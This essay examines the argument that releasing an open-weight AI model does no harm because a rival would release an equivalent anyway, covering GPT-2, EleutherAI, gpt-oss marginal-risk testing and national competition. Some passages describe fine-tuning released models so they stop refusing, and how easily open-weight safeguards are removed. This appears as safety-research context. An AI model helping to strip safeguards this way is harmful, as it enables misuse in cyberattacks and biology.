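# The argument that someone else would have released an AI model anyway

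## What the argument claims

The inevitability argument for publishing AI models is that releasing one does little or no extra harm, because someone else would have released an equivalent one anyway. OpenAI, an AI developer in San Francisco, gave a clear early statement of the facts behind this argument when it decided against publishing the full version of GPT-2, a language model it had trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. In its announcement of 14 February 2019, *Better language models and their implications*, OpenAI said it was withholding the full model because of the danger of deceptive, biased or abusive text at scale, and offered researchers a much smaller version to experiment with. It also granted that "some researchers have the technical capacity to reproduce and open source our results". It hoped only that withholding the model would limit which organisations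 could publish first and give the AI community more time to discuss the implications of such systems.

So OpenAI accepted that others could build the model but still withheld it. Someone who accepts the inevitability argument would conclude from the same concession that withholding it was pointless. The argument needs several steps to get from "others can build this" to "so publishing it does no wrong", and defining a few terms first will make those steps easier to examine one at a time.

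### Open weights and what a release changes

A language model's behaviour depends on its parameters, or weights, which are numbers that training adjusts. The full GPT-2 has 1.5 billion of them. A model has open weights when anyone can download and run it. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) uses the same criterion, so it counts a model as open if the developer publishes the weights but keeps the training data and code private. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private and can restrict or cut off a user's access.

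Publishing the weights permanently ends that control. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes how users can copy the model, fine-tune it (train it further on their own data), host it themselves or pass it on, all without the developer seeing. Taking down the download page doesn't remove the copies people already have. A licence can forbid harmful uses, but its terms are hard to enforce, and malicious users can easily ignore them.

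Supporters and critics of open release agree that developers lose control of model weights once they release them. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter in favour of open weights with more than 270 signatories, concedes this. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI developer Anthropic, wrote on its website the same month that nobody can withdraw weights after release. Krikorian (2026), in *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?*, disputes only how much the loss of control matters. Krikorian is chief technology officer at Mozilla, which signed the letter. He points out that a developer can revoke access only for its own customers, and he thinks the people Amodei worries about were never customers.

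A developer can therefore publish a withheld model later but cannot undo a release. In a staged release, the developer takes advantage of this by publishing smaller or more restricted versions before the full model. OpenAI adopted this method for GPT-2 in May 2019 so that people could assess each stage before the next. It released a version with 345 million parameters and shared larger ones with selected partners.

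Withholding a model keeps it out of circulation only until someone else releases an equivalent. Replication means training a model from scratch to match an existing one, whether or not the new model is released. A replacement release is the equivalent release that another developer would have made if the first had held back, and the replacement time is how long that release would have taken to arrive.

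The dispute centres on the counterfactual effect of a release, which is the difference between what happens after it and what would have happened without it. That alternative includes any replacement releases and other changes that would have happened anyway, so simply comparing the world before and after the release can be very misleading.

Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, puts this into a formula. Suppose an actor without the model finds an adequate substitute at a random time, at a constant rate of λ per year, and suppose the model is worth q to an actor who has it. Publishing today then raises that actor's expected capability, t years from now, by

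q × e^(−λt)

which is the model's worth multiplied by the chance that the actor would still have had no substitute. Commey's illustrative rates are 0.95 a year for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders spread across many organisations. On those rates a release adds, one year on, about 39 per cent of the model's worth to the adversaries and about 50 per cent to the defenders. Opportunistic misusers hardly look for substitutes at all, so their λ is close to zero and they gain nearly the whole of q. These rates are assumptions that Commey chose to show how the model works, and nobody has measured them.

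In the formula, a release has a separate counterfactual effect for each kind of user, and λ adds up several routes to a substitute: independent development, theft, leaks, distillation (training one model on another's outputs), access bought through intermediaries, and rival releases. The phrase "someone else would have released it" tends to obscure both points. Of these routes, only an open rival release serves everyone at once. The inevitability argument amounts to the claim that such a release is coming and will make λ large even for people who would never have looked for a substitute.

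### The five premises

Spelled out, the argument runs as follows.

1. Another developer can build an equivalent model.
2. That developer will also choose to publish it.
3. It will do so soon.
4. Its release will be no safer than the one under consideration.
5. A release that leaves the outcome unchanged does no wrong.

Premises 1 to 4 are predictions. If they all hold, releasing the model has almost no counterfactual effect. The decision to release is then not pivotal, meaning that it does not determine the outcome, given what everyone else does. Premise 5 is a moral claim, which the argument needs in order to conclude that a release that makes no difference is not wrong. Any one of the five premises can be false while the other four are true.

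Premise 1 is that someone else could build an equivalent model. In 2019, building an equivalent of GPT-2 looked cheap. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019) estimated the cost the day after the announcement. OpenAI's previous model had needed eight graphics processors for a month, and GPT-2 had about ten times as many parameters, so a developer in a hurry would need about eighty processors. Renting them from Amazon would cost around $50,000 for the month, or perhaps double that with trial and error. A patient developer could buy eight processors and train the model in ten months for about $20,000. A great many organisations could afford that, but these estimates don't show that they could afford a model that costs far more to train. A government can also make premise 1 false. Amodei wants the United States to keep advanced chips from China and to stop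 industrial-scale distillation, because he thinks that without both, Chinese developers could not build models as strong as they do now.

Being willing to publish a model is separate from being able to reproduce it. OpenAI distinguished the two in February 2019, when it wrote of organisations that "may choose" to reproduce and publish GPT-2. Six months later it reported that it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, but nobody had yet publicly released a full-size model. Commercial reasons could again lead developers to withhold models they are able to build. *Open Weight Durability* (2026) attributes today's open releases to overinvestment in AI, the lead that OpenAI and Anthropic hold over everyone else, the prestige of open development, and lax regulation. On this view, a Chinese developer that overtook the American leaders would probably stop publishing its weights,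 and so would fail premise 2 even though it satisfied premise 1 better than anyone else.

The argument also depends on how soon the replacement would have arrived. If it would have taken three years, the first release made the model available three years earlier. Even while setting out the case for releasing GPT-2, Howard expected that withholding it would gain at least a couple of months, which he considered a good thing. He compared a release without warning to a zero-day in computer security, where someone exposes a flaw before anyone has had time to prepare for it. How soon is soon enough depends on what people could do in the meantime, so no fixed period suits every model.

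Premise 4 concerns how the rival would have released its model. Of two equally capable models released in the same week, one can still do more damage because its developer skipped testing or left out safeguards. Safeguards on open weights can be removed, but in Commey's model they still have value because they deter casual misusers who lack the skill or patience to remove them. His baseline assumes that they deter 62 per cent of opportunistic misuse, and on that assumption a safeguarded release does much better than a minimally restricted release of the same model. So if the rival would have released its model with safeguards or in stages, a developer that releases first without those precautions has changed the outcome.

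Finally, even if all four predictions are correct, a person might still hold a developer responsible for the harm its own release does. A dealer in stolen goods does not usually escape punishment by pointing out that there is another dealer across the street. Whether publishing a model is comparable is an ethical question that forecasts about rival developers cannot settle.

### Four versions of the argument

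People who say that holding back is useless may have any of four claims in mind, and the claims need different premises.

**Equivalents are already out.** Krikorian makes this kind of claim when he notes that Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, already hosts two million open models, many of which run on a laptop. In this version, premises 1 to 3 are no longer predictions, because someone has already built and published an equivalent. It remains to show that the existing models are no safer than the new one (premise 4) and that adding another does no wrong (premise 5). The argument depends on whether the models really are equivalent. Commey stresses that a substitute is adequate only for a particular capability. A model may match another at finding software flaws but be worse at carrying out an intrusion unaided. The number of available models therefore doesn't establish equivalence,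 but a test on the task in question can. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* reports that when OpenAI tested its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b on troubleshooting and hands-on knowledge relevant to biological weapons, open models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot AI performed comparably. This version of the argument is closely related to the idea of marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what people can already do with existing models and other tools.

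**Equivalents are about to come out.** This version depends on all five premises, three of them as forecasts of what another developer will be able to do, decide to do and actually do by a certain date. OpenAI used a limited form of it in May 2019, when it listed the "likelihood and timing of future replication and publication by others" among its reasons for releasing the 345-million-parameter GPT-2. That phrase covers premises 1, 2 and 3. OpenAI also considered other factors, such as evidence of misuse and the demand for beneficial uses. Today the forecast is commonly based on the open-weight lag, the time between the first closed model at a level of capability and the first open-weight model that matches it. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, a blog post of August 2026, puts the lag at about six months and predicts that it will stay there.

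**A worse actor will release a model if we do not.** In August 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said this was one of several reasons for releasing the gpt-oss models, and an important one. NDTV quotes him as saying that "if we didn't do it", the world would have ended up building mostly on Chinese open models. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta made a similar argument a year later, when Meta released the open-weight model Muse Glimmer. According to Fortune, he wrote that restricting foreign open models would not be an effective solution and that the goal should be for American ones to be the best in the world.

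This version needs premises 1 to 3, with the rival as the other developer. It also needs a stronger form of premise 4, in which the rival's release is worse rather than just no safer. It does not need premise 5, because if publishing leads to a better outcome than holding back, the developer can defend the release as an improvement without claiming that it changes nothing. But it does assume that the developer's release would displace the rival's. If the rival publishes anyway, both models will be in circulation, and the benefit has to come from people choosing the first developer's model. The developer also has to specify what "worse" means. For Altman it meant a world that depends on Chinese models, which is different from those models being easier to misuse. A dangerous rival might also publish nothing. Amodei's main fear is a model that an authoritarian state trains in secret and gives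 only to its army and security services, and in that case premise 2 fails.

One version of the argument is that a withheld model would be stolen or leaked anyway. In July 2024, according to the South China Morning Post's *Meta’s Zuckerberg puts faith in open-source AI*, Zuckerberg argued that closing American models would not keep them from China, because America's adversaries are "great at espionage" and a model that fits on a thumb drive is relatively easy to steal. This version does not depend on premises 1 and 2, because no other developer has to build a model or choose to publish it. It still needs its own versions of premise 3 (the theft happens soon) and premise 4 (the model does as much harm in the thief's hands as it would in public).

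To reach the full conclusion about harm, this version must assume either that stolen copies spread to everyone or that the thief was the only user worth worrying about. It also needs premise 5, as before. A state that steals a model may well keep it to itself, in which case the public still does not have it. Commey considers a state that already has a substitute. Withholding the model does not change that state's capability and may deprive defenders of a useful tool, but it still keeps the model from opportunistic misusers.

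### Where the main replies strike

One objection to premise 2 is that the argument makes itself true. If each developer publishes because it expects the others to, their willingness to publish results partly from the argument and so is not independent evidence for the argument.

A different reply appeals to the unilateralist's curse. When any one of several well-meaning agents can take an action alone, the action tends to be taken too often, because the most optimistic agent decides. If other developers could have published and did not, their restraint is evidence against premise 2. The curse also gives the developer reason to be less confident in its own judgement of premises 3 and 4, because the developer most inclined to publish is likely to be the one whose estimates are too optimistic.

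How long others took to match withheld models is mainly a test of premise 3. It also tests premise 2 in cases where a group replicated a model and then withheld it. The remaining reply is that even if every prediction in the argument is correct and someone else would have released the model, releasing it may still not be justified. This is an objection to premise 5.

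## The case that withholding a model changes little

In 2020 OpenAI published a paper on GPT-3, a much larger successor to GPT-2, but kept the weights and sold access to the model as an online service. EleutherAI, a group of volunteers using donated computing power, set out to build a similar model and publish the weights. Many people raised safety concerns, which the group answered in a blog post, *Why Release a Large Language Model*. The group ranked AI safety among the most important problems anyone could work on and accepted that every release involves a trade-off, but was "quite certain" that this one would leave society better off.

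### Why EleutherAI thought the damage was done

EleutherAI claimed that more than 99 per cent of the damage from GPT-3 was done when its paper appeared. On this view, the only secret was that the method works, and the paper revealed it. GPT-3 is a transformer, a standard kind of neural network, and the paper showed that building one on that scale was simple in principle. Howard had made a similar point about GPT-2, writing that in developing a technology, showing that a solution exists is usually harder than solving the particular engineering problem.

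Once people know that a method works, others with enough money can replicate it. Researchers had found scaling laws, regular relationships between a model's size and its performance. As long as these held, an organisation could get the same capability by spending more. EleutherAI cited OpenAI's own estimate that its lead over replications would last about six months at best. EleutherAI also named six large models from other organisations, including Megatron-LM, HyperCLOVA and Wudao 2.0. It added that if a group of volunteers on the internet could build such a model, almost anyone could.

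EleutherAI expected the most dangerous 1 per cent of actors to cause more than 99 per cent of the damage from such technologies. It thought that trying to keep the technology from these actors was futile, and that the best anyone could do was help the rest of society study it and use it well.

Both 99 per cent figures are guesses, but they are consistent. If the worst 1 per cent of actors do nearly all the damage, and the paper is all they need to build a copy, then publishing the weights adds only the damage that everyone else would do. This is true only once the worst actors have their copies. At Commey's illustrative rate for sophisticated adversaries, the share of the damage that the release adds would take nearly five years to fall below 2 per cent. That rate may be far too slow for GPT-3, which several organisations were already matching. Still, "over 99 per cent" is a long-run figure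 that can be badly wrong for the first year.

The argument also holds only if the dangerous actors are well funded. EleutherAI's examples of replication come from companies and research institutes, which had the money but were not obviously going to spread propaganda online on a large scale. A government planning a disinformation campaign has the money to replicate a model, but a lone fraudster doesn't, so the paper is nearly useless to him without the weights.

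EleutherAI also denied that delaying releases would protect public debate from machine-written propaganda. It pointed out that troll farms are already cheap and easy to run, and that social media algorithms already amplify disinformation. It said that keeping models behind a paid service looked a lot like security theatre, because doing so costs a large company almost nothing and lets it claim to have contributed to safety. EleutherAI wanted researchers to study the attacks and develop countermeasures instead. It compared language models to Photoshop, which nobody had thought it sensible to ban.

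In *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, a 2019 essay in The Gradient, Hugh Zhang distinguishes destructive technologies, such as engineered viruses, from deceptive ones, such as deepfakes. He argues that a deceptive technology loses most of its power once people know about it. Stalin could erase his enemies from photographs because few people realised that photographs could be altered. People who have grown up with Photoshop are harder to fool in this way. If Zhang is right, public familiarity with text generators is a defence against them, and withholding them delays that familiarity. He doesn't show that readers become sceptical quickly enough, and general scepticism may also stop people believing things that are true.

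### The argument from unequal access

EleutherAI put safety research first among its reasons. Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, requires access to the model. Some abilities worth studying, such as getting noticeably better at a task after seeing a few examples, also seem to appear only in large models. EleutherAI took very seriously the possibility that the first AI able to transform society would be a scaled-up transformer with no radically new ideas. In that case, researchers should study large transformers now, before they become dangerous. The companies that had built such models could already do this, but researchers with few resources could not.

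Combined with the claim about heavy-tailed harm, this supports the argument that withholding a model does little to prevent the worst misuse but blocks a lot of useful work. The most dangerous actors can afford to copy the model, while most academics, small firms and independent safety researchers cannot.

The argument from unequal access is stronger than the argument from inevitability alone because it gives a reason to release the model, namely that the release helps people who would otherwise go without. The claim that a release changes nothing is not a reason to make it. If an equivalent model would be public next month anyway, safety researchers would have it next month too, so most of the benefit of releasing now disappears along with the harm. The argument from unequal access also doesn't need premise 5, since the release is meant to improve the outcome and not just leave it unchanged.

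But the argument from unequal access is strongest when premise 2, that another developer will choose to publish, is false. Access is unequal only if other organisations can replicate the model but don't publish what they build. If they do publish, the poorer researchers get a model without EleutherAI's help. EleutherAI's position is consistent, because it says that well-funded actors are acquiring the capability but never predicts that one of them will release a model.

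The argument depends on how the harm is distributed. Open weights also reach malicious people with little money, the opportunistic misusers who in Commey's model gain nearly the full value of a release. If those people do 1 per cent of the damage, the benefits to everyone else can easily outweigh it. But if a model lets one person with few resources do enormous harm, withholding it would have kept out some of the most dangerous people, and the argument fails for that model. EleutherAI's estimate may have been reasonable for a text generator in the age of troll farms, but it would need new support before being applied to a model that can help with a cyberattack.

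Howard had already made a similar argument about GPT-2. He thought the most likely misuse was by a foreign power that wanted to influence an election, and that a cost of around $100,000 would exclude small organisations but not a foreign power. The only practical defence he could see was to use the same tools to identify disinformation and push back against it. He expected this to work much better if many people had the tools, citing Wikipedia and open-source software as evidence that large groups are better at creating than at destroying. He also thought that people need to be able to try a model to understand what it can do and make informed decisions about it.

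Howard was presenting the side of the debate that he thought had received too little careful attention, but on whether OpenAI should release GPT-2, he wrote, "Frankly, I don't know." He was sure that people would use the model maliciously. He thought that releasing it would make this happen sooner, while withholding it would leave fewer defences and less understanding.

### The students who published OpenGPT-2

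Later in 2019, while OpenAI was still withholding the full GPT-2, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues at Brown University published a replication of it and explained their reasons in *OpenGPT-2: We Replicated GPT-2 Because You Can Too*. They wrote that OpenAI's strategy relied on the model being difficult to replicate without specialised knowledge. They believed they had refuted this premise, because two master's students with no previous experience in language modelling had reproduced many of the GPT-2 paper's results. They concluded that an "overwhelming number" of interested parties could do the same.

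Their second reason was defence. Earlier research on Grover, another text generator, had shown that large language models were then the most effective way to counter text written by such models. Gokaslan and colleagues considered publication a reasonable first step against future abuse because others could replicate GPT-2 anyway and defenders needed models like it.

It is unclear how much the students' success proves. They adapted Grover's code, changing few of its settings, and Google donated computing power worth about $50,000. An attacker would have had the same code but would have needed to pay for the computing. The students' model also matched GPT-2 only roughly, with similar reported scores on most of the standard datasets. Their work still showed that a small team without expertise could replicate the model, which is premise 1, but not that anyone else would have published the result.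 The earlier replicators that OpenAI knew of had not published theirs.

### Where these supporters drew the line

EleutherAI would withhold the weights of a "truly unprecedentedly large model", with say one quadrillion parameters, because no one could know what such a system might be capable of. That is more than 5,000 times the size of GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. The group was willing to publish a model of GPT-3's size because GPT-3 already existed and no malicious AI had taken over the world. This is good evidence that models of that size could not cause such a catastrophe, but it is weaker evidence about fraud or harassment, because OpenAI controlled who could use GPT-3, while anyone could use an open copy.

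The limit also means that only developers behind the frontier can use the argument, because they can point to a comparable model that people have been using for some time. And if EleutherAI would withhold an unprecedented model, it must think that withholding sometimes achieves something, even though others with enough money could in principle replicate that model too. Connor Leahy, one of the group's founders, had called off the publication of a GPT-2 replication in 2019.

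Zhang distinguished between destructive and deceptive technologies. He thought that nobody should ever make sufficiently dangerous destructive technologies easily accessible. He predicted that others would independently replicate any such discovery within years, if not months, unless some external force stopped the research. He concluded that refusing to publish is not enough and that society must also heavily restrict access to the technology and the knowledge behind it, as it does with uranium. So a forecast that others will catch up can support stronger controls just as well as it can support publication. Even for deceptive technologies, he accepted a small delay between the paper and the code, and he suggested that OpenAI commit to a date for releasing GPT-2.

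### If American developers hold back

By 2025 many supporters of open weights in the United States were arguing about countries more than about individual developers. That January DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that came close to the best American ones. Altman then admitted that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about opening up its models (Fortune, 2025). When OpenAI released the gpt-oss models that August, he said he was excited for the world to be building on open AI created in the United States and based on democratic values. Aaron Levie, head of the software company Box, warned that Chinese firms could dominate if American ones fell behind, according to Axios' *OpenAI's new models reshape the race with China* (2025).

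OpenAI's post on the release, *Open weights and AI for all* (2025), argues that AI models are a form of soft power, because the country whose models are most widely adopted shapes the standards that others follow. It says open weights would give "swing states", countries that might align with either side, an incentive to build on "democratic AI and not autocratic AI". This argument does not address whether the models could do harm, which OpenAI examined in a separate risk study.

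The US government shares the aim. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 has a section on the need to "encourage open-source and open-weight AI". Ramaswamy and Perault (2026) describe the plan in *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI*, written for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with a financial interest in the AI industry. As evidence of China's lead, they report that 80 per cent of developers building with open-source tools use Chinese ones. They also cite a study by the firm and OpenRouter, which routes requests to many different models, that found open Chinese models accounted for as much as 30 per cent of all AI usage in some weeks of 2025. By January 2026, they add, people had downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models more than 700 million times.

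These figures are good evidence that Chinese developers publish their weights and that people use them. But Ramaswamy and Perault also argue that American restraint contributed to China's lead, because talk of licensing and bans after ChatGPT launched in 2022 probably discouraged American developers from publishing theirs. The national argument is therefore that withholding has little effect on whether strong open models exist but a large effect on which country makes them.

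Zuckerberg's essay of August 2026 has the same structure. According to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026), he wrote that slowing American releases "even by a month" could add significant risk to American leadership while foreign models race ahead. But he also wrote that export controls on chips "have been successful for slowing the progress of foreign labs", as quoted in The Nightly's *What you need to know from Mark Zuckerberg's 6500-word vision* (2026). So he thinks American policy has already changed the pace of foreign development. And if one month matters so much in the race, a month's delay is probably also of some use to the people preparing defences.

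Most of Zuckerberg's defence of openness does not depend on China. In *The Future is for Everyone*, he says the defining questions are who will have access to superintelligence and what people will direct it towards, and he calls a balance of power the foundation of safety. He told Axios that centralisation worries him more than any specific risk that other people discuss. Someone could hold this view even if no rival were about to release anything. Nolan (2026), in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*, suggests that Meta may also have a commercial motive, which is to regain momentum after its recent models fell short of those from OpenAI and Anthropic.

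The R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, argues in *Model Panic* that capability spreads even when a developer restricts a model. Its example is Claude Mythos, which Anthropic announced in April 2026 but released to only a few organisations because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. R Street says that within weeks the security firms Vidoc and Aisle achieved comparable results on the same code by running many older open-weight models in parallel. Aisle compared this to having "a thousand adequate detectives" search everywhere instead of one brilliant detective. Sakana AI, a Japanese developer, reported that a similarly designed system matched Mythos.

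This is the most direct evidence any of these supporters offer, because it concerns a dangerous capability and not just general quality. But it supports a narrower conclusion than the one R Street draws. R Street credits Mythos with carrying out multi-step exploits autonomously, and it does not report that the security firms did the same. The firms were also skilled defenders who knew how to coordinate many models, so their success without Mythos is weak evidence of what a casual attacker could do.

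R Street adds that restrictions send users elsewhere. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department cut off access to two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for 18 days over concerns about cyber risk. A day later the Chinese developer Zhipu released GLM 5.2, an open-weight model. R Street says it comes within one percentage point of the leading American models at about a fifth of the price. Zhipu must have trained the model before it knew of the shutdown, so its release did not depend on what the Americans did.

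The Open Source Initiative's *Openness Made All of This Possible* responds to reports in July 2026 that the US government might restrict Americans' access to Chinese open models. It argues that restrictions would not make the models disappear. Researchers elsewhere would keep improving them, while American security researchers would lose the chance to examine them and American startups would lose components they depend on. This is a good argument against banning a model that is already public. It is weaker when a developer is deciding whether to publish a new model, because there may be no public equivalent yet.

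Frank, in *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI*, predicts without qualification that foreign open models will remain available whether or not US policy restricts American developers. R Street is less sure, reporting that Beijing appears to be considering limits on overseas access to China's most advanced models. It treats this as a further reason for America to publish, since American open models might then be the only ones that neither government controls. That may be a good reason to want them, but if Chinese developers stopped publishing, nobody could say that one of them would have released an equivalent anyway, and an American release might become pivotal.

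### What dates can check

Whether Chinese developers will publish strong models is a separate question from whether America ought to lead in AI. People can accept or doubt the forecast whatever they think about American leadership, and only the forecast can be checked against release dates.

| Claim | Kind of claim | What would test it |
|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI: OpenAI's lead over replications is about six months at best | Prediction | The dates of the first replications of GPT-3 |
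| Gokaslan and colleagues: a great many others could replicate GPT-2 | Prediction about ability | How many others did so, and when |
| R Street Institute: restricting a model does not contain the capability | Prediction, with one early case | The dates on which open models match a restricted one on the same task |
| Frank: foreign open models will remain available | Prediction | Whether Chinese developers keep publishing their strongest models |
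| Zuckerberg, quoted by Axios: a month's delay could let foreign models race ahead | Prediction, loosely worded | The gap between American and foreign models before and after a slowdown |
| OpenAI: other countries should build on democratic AI | Who should lead | No date can settle it |
| Zuckerberg: everyone should have access to superintelligence | Who should have access | No date can settle it |

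Even a correct forecast doesn't settle all of the national argument. OpenAI hoped countries would choose American open models instead of Chinese ones. Testing that requires data on which models people adopt after an American release, not just release dates.

### Mistral Large 4

The French developer Mistral gave a more recent justification in October 2026, without arguing that release was inevitable. Journal du Net's *Mistral dévoile Mistral Large 4 et sa recette magique* quotes Guillaume Lample, a co-founder, as saying that some customers have limited or no access to closed models, and so cannot use them to defend themselves against cyberattacks. Mistral, he argued, could give them a model that they own and can use without limit. His colleague Pierre Stock added that no one could ever cut off access to the model, because copies of the weights would be all over the internet. Critics of open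 release object to this permanence, but it is a selling point for a customer who saw the US government switch off two American models in June.

Mistral still released the model in stages. From 6 October it offered a preview through its own service, where it could monitor use and block malicious requests. It also planned to give cybersecurity firms and public authorities separate access to test the model's cyber capabilities before wider release. It published the weights on 29 October, according to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*. Mistral acknowledged that the model could make real attacks easier and said it had adapted the safeguards in response. By Mistral's own measurements, the model refuses 96.6 per cent of malicious requests about cyberattacks, the highest rate the company found among open models.

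Mistral could have argued that equivalent models were already available, since its own documentation ranks Chinese open models above Mistral Large 4 on a general capability index. But that ranking also weakens the argument that the release gives defenders access they lacked, because defenders without access to closed models could already download a Chinese open model. Mistral's release helps them only if its model is better at defensive work than the open models they already had, or if they are unwilling to rely on a Chinese model.

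## Rules that compare a model with those already released

Developers have made a general rule, called the marginal-risk test, from comparisons like the one between Mistral Large 4 and the models defenders could already download. The rule also covers attackers. If they can already download a model that does what they need, another adds little danger, so the test counts only what a new model adds. Developers can use it to measure whether equivalent models are already available instead of just asserting that they are.

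### The marginal-risk test

Sayash Kapoor of Princeton, Rishi Bommasani of Stanford and 23 colleagues set out the test in February 2024, in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. Several of them worked for organisations that publish or promote open models, including Meta, EleutherAI and Hugging Face. They adapted the test from computer security, where analysts describe an attack in detail before deciding how much to worry about it.

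An analyst using the test first names the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources. The analyst then establishes how much of this harm already happens without open models and how well society already defends against it. After that, the analyst looks for evidence of what open models add and considers how easily defenders could adapt. Finally, the analyst states the assumptions behind the answer and how uncertain it is.

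Kapoor and his colleagues tried the method on two threats, hacking and fake sexual images of real people, and got opposite results. Hackers had long used automated tools to find flaws in software, and defenders could run the same tools on their own systems first. The team knew of no evidence that malicious users had automated this work with open models, so it judged the marginal risk to be low. It made that judgment two years before Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos. Photoshop had made fake sexual images possible for years, but people could fine-tune open image models to depict a particular person, and once someone shared the fine-tuned model, users with no skill could make more. Here the team found a considerable marginal risk, with victims already harmed, which shows that the test can count against open release.

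The team also checked seven earlier studies of misuse against its steps and found six of them incomplete. The team added that an incomplete study may still be right about the danger, but does not on its own show that open models have increased that danger.

Proposals differ on whether a developer should release an open model when tests of its risks are inconclusive. *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, argues that powerful open models should be allowed by default and restricted only when they pose an unacceptable risk that no less burdensome measure can reduce. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), written for the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, argues that developers should open a model only on credible evidence that its risks can be reduced, because waiting for clear evidence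 of harm could be a serious mistake. Under this second rule, a developer would withhold a model after an inconclusive test that would not prevent its release under the first.

The result also depends on what the analyst compares the model with. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* allows several baselines: the world as it is, a closed release of the same model, or a hypothetical alternative. Open weights appear to add more risk over a closed release if the closed model's safeguards work well than if users can easily get round them. According to the paper, the test is not a complete method for deciding on a release, because it doesn't weigh benefits against risks and covers only known risks.

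A 2023 US executive order told the Department of Commerce to report on the risks and benefits of open models. One of the department's agencies, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, published a report in July 2024 that also covered marginal risk. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025. By that summer, OpenAI was applying a marginal-risk test to one of its own models.

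### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

Before OpenAI released the gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers tried to find out how much harm an attacker could do with them. Earlier developers had mostly reported how often an open model refused unsafe requests. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) points out that refusal rates describe the model as released, while an attacker can retrain it. The researchers therefore made versions of the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, that almost never refused, and trained them to be as capable as possible in biology and in cybersecurity.

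The study assumed an attacker who could spend a million dollars or more on computing but could not train a comparable model from scratch. This is a sensible choice for studying marginal risk, because such an attacker depends on someone else publishing the weights and so gains more from a release than someone who could build the model.

Wallace and colleagues compared the retrained versions with o3, a closed OpenAI model. In biology, the comparison also included open models from three Chinese developers: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

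| Tests of retrained gpt-oss | Compared with o3 | Compared with open models |
|---|---|---|
| Biology, OpenAI's own four tests | One point better on one test, worse on the others | Level with or slightly ahead of the best on three tests, clearly ahead on the fourth |
| Biology, four tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit | About equal on average | About 3 to 5 points ahead of DeepSeek R1-0528 with web browsing |
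| Cybersecurity | Matched or worse | No comparison |

The comparison with o3 shows little about what the release added. OpenAI can monitor people who use o3 and cut them off, so publishing an equally capable model would still give attackers something new. For the biology tests, Wallace and colleagues used a version of o3 that does not refuse, as a stand-in for what an attacker might get by tricking a closed model, which assumes the tricks work very well. The comparison is more useful as a check on the absolute level of danger. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below "High", the level at which its rules require special safeguards, so a model that does no better than o3 is probably below it too.

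Only the comparison with open models bears on the inevitability argument. From it, Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological capability without significantly advancing the frontier. They retrained only their own model, so they probably underestimated what an attacker could get from the others, and the true gap may be smaller than the one they measured. They also accepted that a determined attacker might get more out of gpt-oss than they did. They had no cybersecurity scores from other open models, so that part of the case for release rested on gpt-oss being weak at cybersecurity. Like o3, it failed every exercise in a simulated network unless the testers gave it hints.

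The researchers say these results contributed to the decision to release the model. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group, a committee of its own leaders, reviewed the testing and concluded that even the retrained model did not reach High in either area. OpenAI thus had two grounds for release: the model was not dangerous enough to need special safeguards, and it was not much better than what people could already download. The second alone might not have been enough, because OpenAI's rules require robust safeguards before it deploys a High model, and refusals that anyone can train away seem unlikely to qualify.

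Some supporters of open release dislike this way of deciding. A commentary in AI Frontiers notes that OpenAI approved gpt-oss partly because it was behind the closed frontier, which moved again two days later when OpenAI released GPT-5. The commentary argues that American developers have an unspoken consensus to publish models that trail the frontier and keep the best ones closed, which leaves everyone else renting their most capable tools from a few firms. The marginal-risk test does encourage developers to hold back their best models, because a model far ahead of every public one will usually fail it. EleutherAI, by contrast, accepted a similar limit when it said it would withhold a model of unprecedented size.

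### What company policies say about rivals

Company safety policies also refer to other developers' models, even when the company does not plan to publish weights. The "Marginal risk" section of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers the case where another developer builds or releases a system with dangerous capabilities but without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. OpenAI may then lower the safeguards it requires of itself in that area.

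Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this provision, quoting OpenAI's statement that "we may adjust our requirements". The statement comes from OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which then sets conditions for any adjustment. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that the situation has changed, judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the adjustment publicly, and still keep its safeguards "at a level more protective" than the rival's.

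The last condition gives little protection if the rival has published weights with no working safeguards, because almost anything is more protective than that. Protection then depends mostly on the condition about overall risk, which is the marginal-risk test again, applied by the company that wants to release the model. But requiring confirmation is a real constraint, since OpenAI can't use this clause just because it expects a rival to release something dangerous next year.

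OpenAI's framework treats release and development separately, and considers rival companies in both. When the Safety Advisory Group decides whether a model is safe enough to deploy, it must consider the risk that other companies' deployed models already create. The marginal-risk clause is broader because it applies to all the safeguards OpenAI requires in a given area, which for models at the highest level, "Critical", include safeguards during development.

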